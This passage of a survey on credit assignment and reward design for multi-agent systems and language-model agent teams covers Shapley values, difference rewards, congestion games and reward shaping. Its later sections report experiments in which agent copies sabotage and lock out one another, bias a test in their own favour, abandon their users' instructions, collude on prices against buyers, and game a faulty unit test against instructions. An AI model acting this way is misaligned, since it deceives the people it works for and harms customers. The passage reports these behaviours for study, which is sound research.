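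VDN and QMIX both have trouble when the best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Suppose two cleaning robots reach a large bin. If both lift, the team earns 10. If only one lifts, it spills the rubbish and the team loses 5. If both wait, the reward is 0. Lifting is better than waiting when the partner lifts and worse when the partner waits, and no single ranking of a robot's own actions can express this. If each robot currently waits nine times out of ten, lifting earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average and waiting earns −0.5, so VDN would teach both robots to wait. Mahajan and others later found that QMIX's condition can also keep it from the best policy, as Rashid and colleagues acknowledge.

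The parts are also a poor guide to which agents deserve credit, because Sunehag and colleagues require only that the parts together predict the team's result, not that an agent's part match any particular reward.

### Dividing the credit fairly

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, do divide the whole score among the agents. Imagine that they join the team one at a time and that each receives the improvement it brings on arrival. An agent's Shapley value is its average improvement over every possible order of arrival:

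$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{N}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|\mathcal{N}|-|S|-1)!}{|\mathcal{N}|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the full team and $v(S)$ is the score of a smaller group $S$.

Suppose a searcher, a writer and a checker answer questions together. The writer alone gets 30% right, the writer and searcher get 60%, the writer and checker get 42%, and all three get 90%. Without the writer there is no answer, so the score is zero.

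| Order of arrival | Searcher | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, writer, checker | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Searcher, checker, writer | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Writer, searcher, checker | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Writer, checker, searcher | 48 | 30 | 12 |
| Checker, searcher, writer | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Checker, writer, searcher | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| **Average** | **21** | **57** | **12** |

The averages add up to 90. Removing one agent at a time from the full team instead gives 48, 90 and 30. These add up to 168 because improvements that need two agents are counted twice, once for each agent.

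The calculation assumes that the designer can run every possible subgroup. Three agents have 8 subgroups, counting the empty one, ten have 1,024, and 100 have about $10^{30}$. Shapley values also lack the difference reward's guarantee that an agent gains credit whenever it improves the team's result. Suppose the searcher switches to terse notes that only the checker can expand. The full team's score rises from 90 to 93, but the score of the searcher and writer without the checker falls from 60 to 50. The searcher's Shapley value changes by 3/3 − 10/6, about −0.7. The searcher loses credit even though it helped the full team, because its change lowers the score of a smaller team that is never used in practice.

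### What language-model teams add

Teams of language models produce far longer runs than most of these methods were designed for. Zhang cites public figures showing that one version of Moonshot's Kimi Agent Swarm used up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and the next used up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. If 1,500 steps contributed independently and equally to a score, then by the earlier formula, each alternative at a single step would need about 23,500 runs.

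Some steps matter more than others. As Zhang notes, one message explaining why a plan will fail can turn a 1,500-step failure into a success, and a team reward gives it the same credit as a routine message. The set of agents also changes during a run, so Shapley values, which assume a fixed team, do not directly apply. When an orchestrator creates a subagent and the team succeeds, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded without the subagent, and when the orchestrator decides not to create one, there is nothing to examine.

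Few methods assign credit to individual messages. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, which runs to May 2026, 23 attach a reward or credit to individual agents and only two to messages. One rewards messages by how a debate turns out. The other, C3, is the only one that explicitly estimates what would have happened if a message had been different. The collection is not exhaustive, and there is newer work, including LEAD-RL, which assigns credit to subagents' reports.

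### Rescaling the team reward

The cheapest improvement keeps the team reward and changes only its scale. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, runs the same task several times and compares each run's reward $R$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Every agent in a run receives the same $A$. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can destabilise training when some agents act more often than others, or in different circumstances. Suppose seven of eight runs succeed, and the team calls its search agent in only two, one that succeeds and the one that fails. The search agent receives +0.38 for the success and −2.65 for the failure. Training then mostly pushes it away from whatever it did, although the team may have called it only because the question was going badly.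 Dr. MAS instead calculates each agent's $A$ using the mean and standard deviation of the runs in which that agent acted, which gives the search agent +1 and −1.

Feng and colleagues tested this with a solver and a verifier on mathematics, and with three agents on web-style search questions. The agents either shared one set of weights or had separate ones. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for the larger model in each test.

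| Task and model | Weights | Single agent | Team, plain GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

In the last row, the team trained with plain GRPO had stopped calling its search agent. Feng and colleagues blame unstable updates, so this agent went idle for a different reason than the football player did. The paper's headline gain of 15.2% on search is a relative figure, and most of it comes from fixing this one team. The other three search teams gained between 1 and 2.4 percentage points. Even the fixed team was only 1.7 points better than a single trained agent.

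Dr. MAS makes training steadier but does not identify which agents helped. Two agents that act in the same runs still receive the same signal, even if one contributed nothing.

### Removing a subagent

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), gives each subagent a score of its own. It takes its name from Shapley values, but computing those would be too expensive, so it erases one subagent's contribution at a time and checks whether the final answer is still right:

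$$\text{credit}_m = R(\text{full run}) - R(\text{run without } m).$$

This is a difference reward with "no contribution" as the default. The planner, which assigns the work, gets a share of its subagents' positive credits. Every agent also gets the team reward and a small reward for valid tool calls.

With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four sets of research questions, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar method that uses only the team reward. The paper's headline gain of 14% over other teams compares SHARP with an average that includes weaker methods and an untrained team. On MuSiQue, the only set whose questions SHARP had trained on, the score rose from 47.00 to 50.76, a gain of seven or eight questions out of 200. The time to train on a batch nearly doubled, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the finished team used about 9% fewer tokens.

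Even after training, only 13% of subagent calls turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 4.4% did the reverse. The other 83% or so got neither credit nor blame. Some of those calls were surely useless, but in other cases two subagents may have found the same fact. Removing either call then changes nothing, so neither gets credit, even though the team needed one of them. Shapley values would split the credit equally between them.

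In one of the paper's examples of a harmful subagent, the question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The subagent correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not yet exist. The planner repeated this and lost the point. Without the report, it answered "Democratic-Republican" and got the point. The credit correctly measured the subagent's effect on the score, but it trained the subagent to be less accurate about history.

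Li and colleagues also remove an agent, in a team where one model produces the reasoning and another produces the solution. They report frequent gains, but these vary across models and datasets.

### Replacing one message

Removing an agent measures the value of having it there at all. C3, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trace Is the State*, measures whether one particular message was better than others the same agent might have sent:

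1. Run the team and record everything its agents read and write.
2. Return to one message and have the same agent write several alternatives from the same context.
3. Let the rest of the team finish the task from each alternative, several times over.
4. Give each alternative its average result minus the average for the other alternatives.

If one plan leads to a correct solution in three of four attempts and another in one of four, their credits are +0.5 and −0.5. Everything before the message stays fixed, so luck in the earlier steps cannot affect the comparison. The teammates downstream respond to each version of the message, just as the driver must respond to the scout for the scout's credit to make sense.

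The result is correct on average if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. A mathematics team that exchanges only text meets this condition, but a team that browses the web or edits a shared database may not, because restoring its text does not return the websites or database to their earlier state.

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a pair in which one agent writes a plan and the other solves the problem. C3 ranked the alternatives using four continuations of each, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 new continuations. Two 16-continuation rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29.

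They then trained the pair with three methods, each allowed eight attempts per problem. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, C3 scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, which shares one team score, and 69.3% for MAPPO, which uses a critic. C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4% on an easier test. Answers in both tests were limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and different tests, C3 improved on the untrained model by only 2.26 points on average, compared with 1.17 for MAPPO. Some of the large gain on MATH500 may therefore come from learning to finish within a tight limit.

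The training experiments used only two agents. For longer workflows, Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves, ranked the opening agent's alternatives using each half, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Workflow | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 |
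| 4 turns | 0.46 |
| 4 agents, two working in parallel | 0.28 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 |

The decline occurs mainly because the opening message makes less difference to the result in longer chains. The variance in the true values of the alternatives fell from 0.077 in the shortest chain to 0.003 in the longest, while the noise roughly doubled. If the opening message matters so little, ranking the alternatives badly does little harm. But matching the two-agent chain's 0.64 in the ten-agent chain would take on the order of 100 continuations in each half instead of two.

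Longer runs require more of this computation. Trying four alternatives at each decision point, with four continuations each, would take 24,000 continuations for a run with 1,500 decision points. If each continuation covered half the run on average, they would take as much computation as 12,000 complete runs for a single task. Zhang suggests that at this length a team would need a trained model of what would have happened, or a way to reuse past runs, and found no published example of either. Chen and colleagues' critic is a small version of such a model, and more data did not close its gap with C3, even for two agents.

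## Why do sensible individual rewards produce bad group outcomes?

Scoring each agent on its own results takes much less work than calculating its effect on the whole team, and it is sensible for an agent working alone. In a group, however, the same reward can leave every agent no better off than if it had ignored the reward, and some much worse off.

### A hundred agents and two roads

Suppose 100 agents drive to the same place every morning, and each chooses between two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 0.6 minutes for each agent that uses it, so it takes 30 minutes with 50 users and 60 minutes with 100. Each agent's reward is the negative of its own travel time.

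The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so all the agents take it and all of them need 60 minutes. Together they spend 6,000 minutes on the road, as many as if the narrow road did not exist. With $x$ agents on the narrow road, the total is

$$T(x) = 0.6x^2 + 60(100-x) = 4500 + 0.6(x-50)^2,$$

which is lowest when 50 agents take each road. Half of them then arrive in 30 minutes and the rest still need 60, so nobody loses and the group saves 1,500 minutes.

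Selfish agents will not keep to this split. An agent that moves from the wide road to the narrow one cuts its trip from 60 minutes to 30.6, a saving of 29.4. It also delays each of the 50 agents already there by 0.6 minutes, or 30 minutes in all. The group has a net loss of 0.6 minutes, but the agent's reward includes only the 29.4 minutes it saved.

The difference reward includes both. If the default action is to take the wide road, an agent on the wide road earns 0, and an agent on the narrow road with $x$ users earns

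$$D = T(x-1) - T(x) = 60.6 - 1.2x.$$

This is +0.6 with 50 users and −0.6 with 51. Agents gain by joining the narrow road when it has fewer than 50 users and by leaving it when it has more than 50, so the best split is also the only stable one.

The ratio of 6,000 to 4,500, or 4/3, is this example's *price of anarchy*, which compares the outcome of selfish choices with that of the best plan. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) finds the same ratio in the smallest congestion game and recommends computing it before blaming the training algorithm. Better training cannot close this gap, because the selfish agents have already learned the behavior their reward encourages.

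The economist Pigou proposed a similar remedy in 1920, which was to charge each driver for the delay they cause others. Here a toll worth 30 minutes on the narrow road would produce the 50–50 split. But as *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) points out, setting such a toll requires knowing exactly how many people will travel. If the designer expects 25 agents, the toll would be 15 minutes. If 100 turn up instead, 75 of them take the narrow road and their total travel time, including those on the other road, is 4,875 minutes. A difference reward is calculated from the actual traffic, so it needs no forecast.

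Building more roads can even make selfish agents slower, an effect called Braess' paradox. Suppose there are two routes, each with a narrow road like the one above and a wide road that takes 65 minutes. With 50 agents on each route, every trip takes 95 minutes. Then an instant shortcut opens that lets agents use both narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than 60 minutes, so every agent switches to the two narrow roads, and every trip takes 120 minutes. The same can happen to data in a computer network when each router picks the shortest path for its own traffic. In simulations from *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, routers with redesigned individual goals avoided the paradox and consistently beat an ideal shortest-path method.

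### Agreement and sensitivity

Wolpert and Tumer, who developed the theory behind those routers, set two requirements for an individual reward. It should be factored, meaning that it agrees with the global objective, and it should be sensitive to the agent's own action. They call the degree of this sensitivity the reward's *learnability*. In simplified form, the learnability of a reward $g$ for an agent choosing between two actions is

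$$\frac{\big|\,\text{average } g \text{ after one action} - \text{average } g \text{ after the other}\,\big|}{\text{standard deviation of } g \text{ caused by everyone else}}.$$

The two roads show how rewards can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. Suppose one agent is comparing the two roads, and each of the other 99 takes the narrow one with probability 0.8, which makes it too crowded.

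| Reward | Average change from taking the narrow road | Standard deviation on the narrow road |
|---|---|---|
| Own travel time | +11.9 | 2.4 |
| Team reward | −35.6 | 143 |
| Difference reward | −35.6 | 4.8 |

An agent rewarded for its own time quickly learns to take the narrow road, which is bad for the group. The team reward favours the wide road, but the agent needs many mornings to notice. The difference reward also favours the wide road, with about a thirtieth of the noise.

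The requirements conflict because agents affect one another. To agree with the global objective, a reward has to include an agent's effects on everyone else, and those effects depend on what the others are doing. A reward that depended only on the agent's own action would be easy to learn from but would omit those effects. Tumer and Wolpert state that, in general, no set of factored rewards can remove the noise completely for every agent. Even the difference reward varies with the traffic on the narrow road.

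A recent experiment shows how hard this compromise can be in practice. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated traffic on the street maps of Ingolstadt and Provins. In one experiment, 40% of Ingolstadt's 1,035 vehicles learned their routes by reinforcement learning over 10,000 simulated days, and the others behaved like human drivers. Each learning vehicle had the reward

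$$r_i = -e_i - \beta m_i,$$

where $e_i$ is its own travel time, $m_i$ is the total delay it causes others, and $\beta$ sets how much that delay counts. With $\beta = 0$ the vehicle is selfish, and with $\beta = 1$ this is a difference reward whose default is to stay off the road.

Selfish vehicles shortened their own trips by 3.7% and lengthened the human drivers' trips by 1.7%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the human drivers' trips lengthened by only 1.1%, and the average time saving across all traffic rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. Psarou and colleagues add that the learning vehicles also saved more time, but only by 0.05 percentage points, far less than the variation between their three training runs.

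When $\beta$ was raised further, to 0.2, the saving across all traffic fell back to about 0.4%, and larger weights made matters worse, even though a higher $\beta$ should bring the reward closer to the global objective. Noise is a likely cause, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. The delay $m_i$ sums small changes in the trips of about a thousand vehicles, so it probably varies much more from day to day than a vehicle's own travel time. Computing it for every learning vehicle also took about 4.1 million extra simulations, one per vehicle per day.

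To save computation, Psarou and colleagues also gave the reward with $\beta = 0.1$ to only the 10% of learning vehicles whose routes mattered most. Those vehicles' trips became 0.2% longer, while the selfish vehicles' trips became 4.2% shorter. Researchers can assign this reward in a simulation, but a car's owner might well refuse to buy software that uses it.

### When agents divide something real

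A reward in training is only a number, so a designer can give the whole team score to each of 100 agents. But agents from different companies that earn a fee together cannot each receive the whole fee.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed what this costs. Suppose that $n$ agents, at least two, each choose an effort $a_i$ that costs them $v_i(a_i)$. Together they produce an output $x$, and nobody can observe anyone's effort, only the total output. A sharing rule pays agent $i$ an amount $s_i(x)$ and always distributes exactly what the team produced:

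$$\sum_i s_i(x) = x \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Let $a^*$ be the efforts that maximize output minus the total cost of effort, and suppose that every agent's effort in $a^*$ is positive. By the theorem, no such sharing rule makes $a^*$ an equilibrium, because under any such rule at least one agent can gain by changing its effort. The proof in Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) also assumes that output rises smoothly with effort, with constant or diminishing returns, and that costs rise smoothly at a constant or increasing rate.

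When all agents put in the effort that is best for the group, each agent's last bit of effort costs it as much as it adds to output. An agent that works less and cuts output by a small amount $\varepsilon$ therefore saves about $\varepsilon$ in effort costs, so only a pay cut of at least $\varepsilon$ would deter it. Because nobody can tell which agent did less, all $n$ agents must take that cut. Total pay would have to fall by $n\varepsilon$, but there is only $\varepsilon$ less to distribute.

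For example, suppose two agents exert efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$ to produce $x = a_1 + a_2$, at a cost of $a_i^2/2$ each. The group does best when each agent's effort is 1, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 after costs. If they split the output equally, each receives only half of what its effort adds, so each chooses an effort of 0.5. That leaves the group with 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 after costs.

An outsider can solve the problem by sometimes keeping part of the output. Suppose an owner pays each agent 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one agent does its part, the other earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 by doing the same and at most nothing by doing less. Holmstrom concludes that running such schemes is a reason to have an owner, and that firms with an owner have an advantage over partnerships. But the scheme also has a second equilibrium in which both agents do nothing, because reaching the target alone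 would take more effort than the payment is worth.

In training, the designer can use the ordinary team reward, which gives each agent the full $x$, or $2x$ in total, and both then choose an effort of 1. The theorem matters when the agents divide money, computing time or anything else in limited supply. It also assumes that only the total is visible, so logs of what each agent did can weaken it if someone can judge the work from them.

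Auctions have a related problem. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, each bidder pays for the harm its presence does to the others, which makes honest bids the best strategy. Garrido-Merchán treats this payment and the difference reward as the same formula, although the auction payment is calculated by reallocating the items without the bidder, while the difference reward usually holds the other agents' actions fixed. In one example from the monograph, one bidder values item A at 6, another values item B at 5, and a third values only the pair, at 9. The first two win and pay 4 and 3. Those 7 units have to go to someone, and a refund that depended on the bids could again give bidders a reason to lie. *On Optimal Linear Redistribution of VCG Payments in Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2008) cites a theorem of Green and Laffont that no such scheme can guarantee honest bids, the best allocation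 and a balanced budget together.

Language models do not always choose the action that earns them the most reward, as such theorems assume agents do. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let an agent either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or help its partner by giving up some reward to find out which option was dangerous for the partner. Helping made the team succeed, and the agent received a share of the team's total reward of 1. When helping required giving up 0.1, it earned the agent more than the easy question only if the agent's share was above 0.45. The partner followed a script, and each model made 3,015 decisions in which the share and the amount given up varied.

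GPT-5.6 Sol switched to helping almost exactly where helping began to raise its own payoff. It never helped when doing so would lower its payoff by 0.05, and always helped when doing so would raise it by 0.05. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. When asked, both Claude models showed that they understood the payoffs perfectly, and some of their explanations put the partner's safety first.

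But this generosity depended on the setting. When both agents were language models that had to inform each other, fees between 0.15 and 0.30 created a conflict: the pair did best if both helped, but each could gain by leaving the work to the other. Fable 5 helped 56% of the time with no fee and 6% with a fee of 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol became more cooperative in this setting and still helped 70% of the time with a fee of 0.30. So a designer cannot predict from the sharing rule alone what a team of language models will do.

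### Three causes of the same bad result

Selfish rewards are only one way for the hundred drivers to end up with 6,000 minutes:

- **Conflicting objectives.** Each agent wants to shorten its own trip, and they all crowd onto the narrow road.
- **A wrong measure of a shared objective.** All the agents are rewarded for a low total travel time, but the only sensor is on the wide road. They reach a perfect score of zero by all taking the narrow one.
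- **The same choice at once.** The agents have the right difference reward, but they are copies of one program and react to yesterday's traffic in the same way. After a jam on the narrow road, all 100 take the wide one, and the next day all 100 go back.

Changing the rewards can resolve the conflict, but of the other two cases, one needs a better sensor and the other needs agents that behave differently from one another. Experiments with language models often mix these causes. In the experiments below, researchers gave the models goals or rules in a prompt and did not train them on the rewards. The results therefore show how existing models react to such situations. Training on the same rewards might make them behave better or worse.

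### Conflicting objectives

Anthropic created a direct conflict in experiments it published in August 2026. Three copies of one model each had to move the same software to a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Over four hours, copies of every model tested came to assume the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted the endings into four types: force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), truce (all agreed on a solution), and no settlement. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Greater capability also had a drawback, because the Mythos models often locked the others out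 before they made peace.

The software can end up in only one language, so a truce does not give all three users what they asked for. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. Before the contest, the agent working in Rust had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. No individual reward could have satisfied all three instructions, so someone with authority over the software had to choose a language. In many of the peaceful episodes, the agents asked for a person to step in.

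In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the sellers' interests conflicted with their customers'. Three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Agents with no direct channel used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

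The sellers did well by their own rewards, so this is a bad group outcome only if the group includes the buyers, whom no agent had a reason to protect. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that sellers drifted into high prices without a communication channel. Telling the agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion often failed to stop them when collusion was still profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it.

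### A wrong measure of a shared objective

The largest of these studies had no conflict between the agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each of which had to write a working program. One of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

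In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which the software labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. In live teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap could arise because a problem on which one agent finds a cheat may be easy for others to cheat on too. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record while keeping the problems the same. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The results come from several experiments, so small differences mean little.

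| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| One accepted cheat by a teammate | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
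| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

A single sentence about how the system accepted work was enough to make many agents cheat, before any of them had seen a cheat. Agents also copied the same code much more often when the record labeled it as accepted. But rejected cheats spread too, because they still show other agents how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass.

Agents carried the habit over to a new problem in the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Cheats also spread without labels in networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

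Models differed a great deal. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the study does not show how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

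Better credit assignment would not have helped these teams, because a difference reward based on the faulty test would give full credit to the agent whose cheat made the test pass. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings from honest agents reach the team before the code is accepted.

### The same choice at once

Copies of one model often act alike even when they have nothing to gain from it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started a software project at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Their goals didn't conflict, and nobody was measuring the names.

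Identical behaviour becomes wasteful when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, which is more than 20,000 requests per accepted job.

Conflicting objectives played a part here too, because each request improved an agent's own chances but slowed the system for everyone, like one more car on the narrow road. A small charge for each request would discourage this. But the agents also all chose the same extreme strategy at once, so their requests flooded the whole system. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

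Randomness can also help. If each of the hundred drivers tossed a coin every morning, the total would average 4,515 minutes, only 15 more than the best possible, without learning or communication. Computer networks use the same idea when they make senders wait a random time before retrying. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation.

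## Can the reward functions themselves be learned?

The hundred drivers stop crowding the narrow road once they face the right toll, which a person worked out from the formula for travel time. A computer could search for the toll instead. It would set one, let the drivers learn which road to take, add up their travel times and try again:

| Toll on the narrow road (minutes) | Drivers who end up on it | Total travel time (minutes) |
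|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6,000 |
| 15 | 75 | 4,875 |
| 30 | 50 | 4,500 |
| 45 | 25 | 4,875 |

This is a two-level problem. An inner loop trains the agents on a given reward, and an outer loop adjusts that reward to improve the group outcome. If $\eta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward (here just the toll) and $G$ for the group outcome, the outer loop looks for

$$\max_{\eta}\; G\big(\pi^{*}(\eta)\big), \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_i^{*}(\eta) \in \arg\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^{\eta}\;\Big|\;\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i}^{*}(\eta)\Big] \;\text{ for every agent } i.$$

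The second part means that each agent's policy is the best reply, under its own reward, to what the others do.

### What makes the outer loop hard

Each row of the table requires its own training run. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) trained small networks for about five million steps to test one reward in one simulated scenario. A reward with eight weights, each with five possible values, has 390,625 versions, which is too many to test them all.

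The agents also keep adapting to one another. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) calls this the moving-target problem. An outer loop makes it worse by also changing the rewards. On the first morning of a 30-minute toll, all 100 drivers may still take the narrow road out of habit. The total would then still be 6,000 minutes, so an outer loop that measured it that day would reject the best toll.

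A third obstacle is that one reward can lead to several stable outcomes, some much better than others, so the same reward may get very different scores in two training runs. Finally, someone has to specify $G$. The search for a toll works only because a person chose total travel time as $G$.

### A stag hunt

The standard example of several stable outcomes is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, or each can catch a hare alone. One hunter's reward is:

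| | Partner cooperates | Partner acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Act alone | 3 | 3 |

If both cooperate, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both act alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although cooperation is better for everyone. The two cleaning robots at the large bin faced the same kind of choice.

Suppose that the partner cooperates with probability $p$. Cooperating earns $4p$ on average and acting alone earns 3, so cooperation pays only if $p$ is at least 3/4. Now add a bonus of 2 for a hunter who cooperates alone. Cooperation then pays if

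$$4p + 2(1-p) \ge 3,$$

which requires $p$ to be only 1/2.

The bonus makes the hunters much more likely to learn to cooperate. When each hunter starts with a random probability of cooperating and adjusts it by simple gradient ascent, the two end up cooperating without the bonus only if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1.5, which happens in one start out of eight. With the bonus, the sum has to exceed only 1, which happens half the time. A bonus just above 3 would make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner did, and neither hunter would collect it once both had learned to cooperate.

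*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses a measure of risk that leads to the same conclusion. For each equilibrium, it multiplies the amounts the two players would each lose by being the only one to switch. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for cooperation and 3 × 3 = 9 for acting alone, so acting alone is the safer equilibrium. With the bonus of 2, both products are 1, so neither is safer.

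### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

Extra rewards can also create bad equilibria. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the agent receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run the terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

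The total extra reward depends only on the starting state, so it changes the agent's return by the same amount whatever the agent does. The agent's best reply to its teammates therefore stays the same, and so do the equilibria. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved this for any number of agents with shaped rewards. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse that any extra reward that depends on the states but lacks this form would change the equilibria of at least one game.

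Shaping preserves the equilibria but does not determine which one the agents reach. In a one-move stag hunt, it adds the same amount to all four outcomes, so the threshold stays at 3/4. In longer games, it affects what the agents try first, which can lead them to a good equilibrium or a bad one.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two Q-learning agents. The first agent could choose a safe route worth 9 or a risky one, where the pair earned 10 for then picking the same action and lost 10 for picking different ones. Without shaping, the agents found the best outcome in 72% of runs. They found it every time when the potentials rose towards coordination, and never when the potentials rose towards the mismatch. In the latter case they settled on the safe route, which is still an equilibrium of the original game. Agents that received an ordinary bonus for reaching the mismatch learned to mismatch,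 which is not an equilibrium of that game.

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outer loop can revise the potentials during training without losing the guarantee. A designer could therefore let a program search over potentials with little risk of creating a new bad equilibrium. However, this shaping would not help the hundred drivers, because the 50–50 split is not an equilibrium of their selfish rewards and no potential can make it one.

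### Trying many rewards at random

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) use a simple outer loop. They draw many reward functions at random, train a pair of agents on each, and score all the pairs on the original game. They then train the best pair a little further on the original reward.

They first show why this might be needed. In their stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays 4, and a hunter who abandons a cooperating partner gets 3. Two hunters who both act alone get 1 each. A lone cooperator loses heavily. By their theorem, ordinary policy-gradient training from a random start finds cooperation at most 27% of the time if the lone cooperator loses 5, and at most 2% if it loses 100. If the trainer instead draws all four payoffs at random $N$ times, at least one of the resulting pairs cooperates with probability

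$$1 - 0.6^N$$

or more, which is over 99% for ten draws. The size of the penalty no longer matters, because the agents never train with it until the end.

Tang and colleagues also tried the method on Agar.io, a game where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can surround prey together, but the larger player may eat the smaller one. In the version with no penalty for being eaten, agents trained with reward randomisation scored 8.9, compared with 3.3 for a population of agents trained on the original reward.

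Part of that gain came from agents taking turns letting each other eat pieces of them. The original scoring gave the eater points and took none from the agent being eaten. The outer loop selected for this loophole because it used the same scoring to pick the winner.

### Agents that reward themselves or one another

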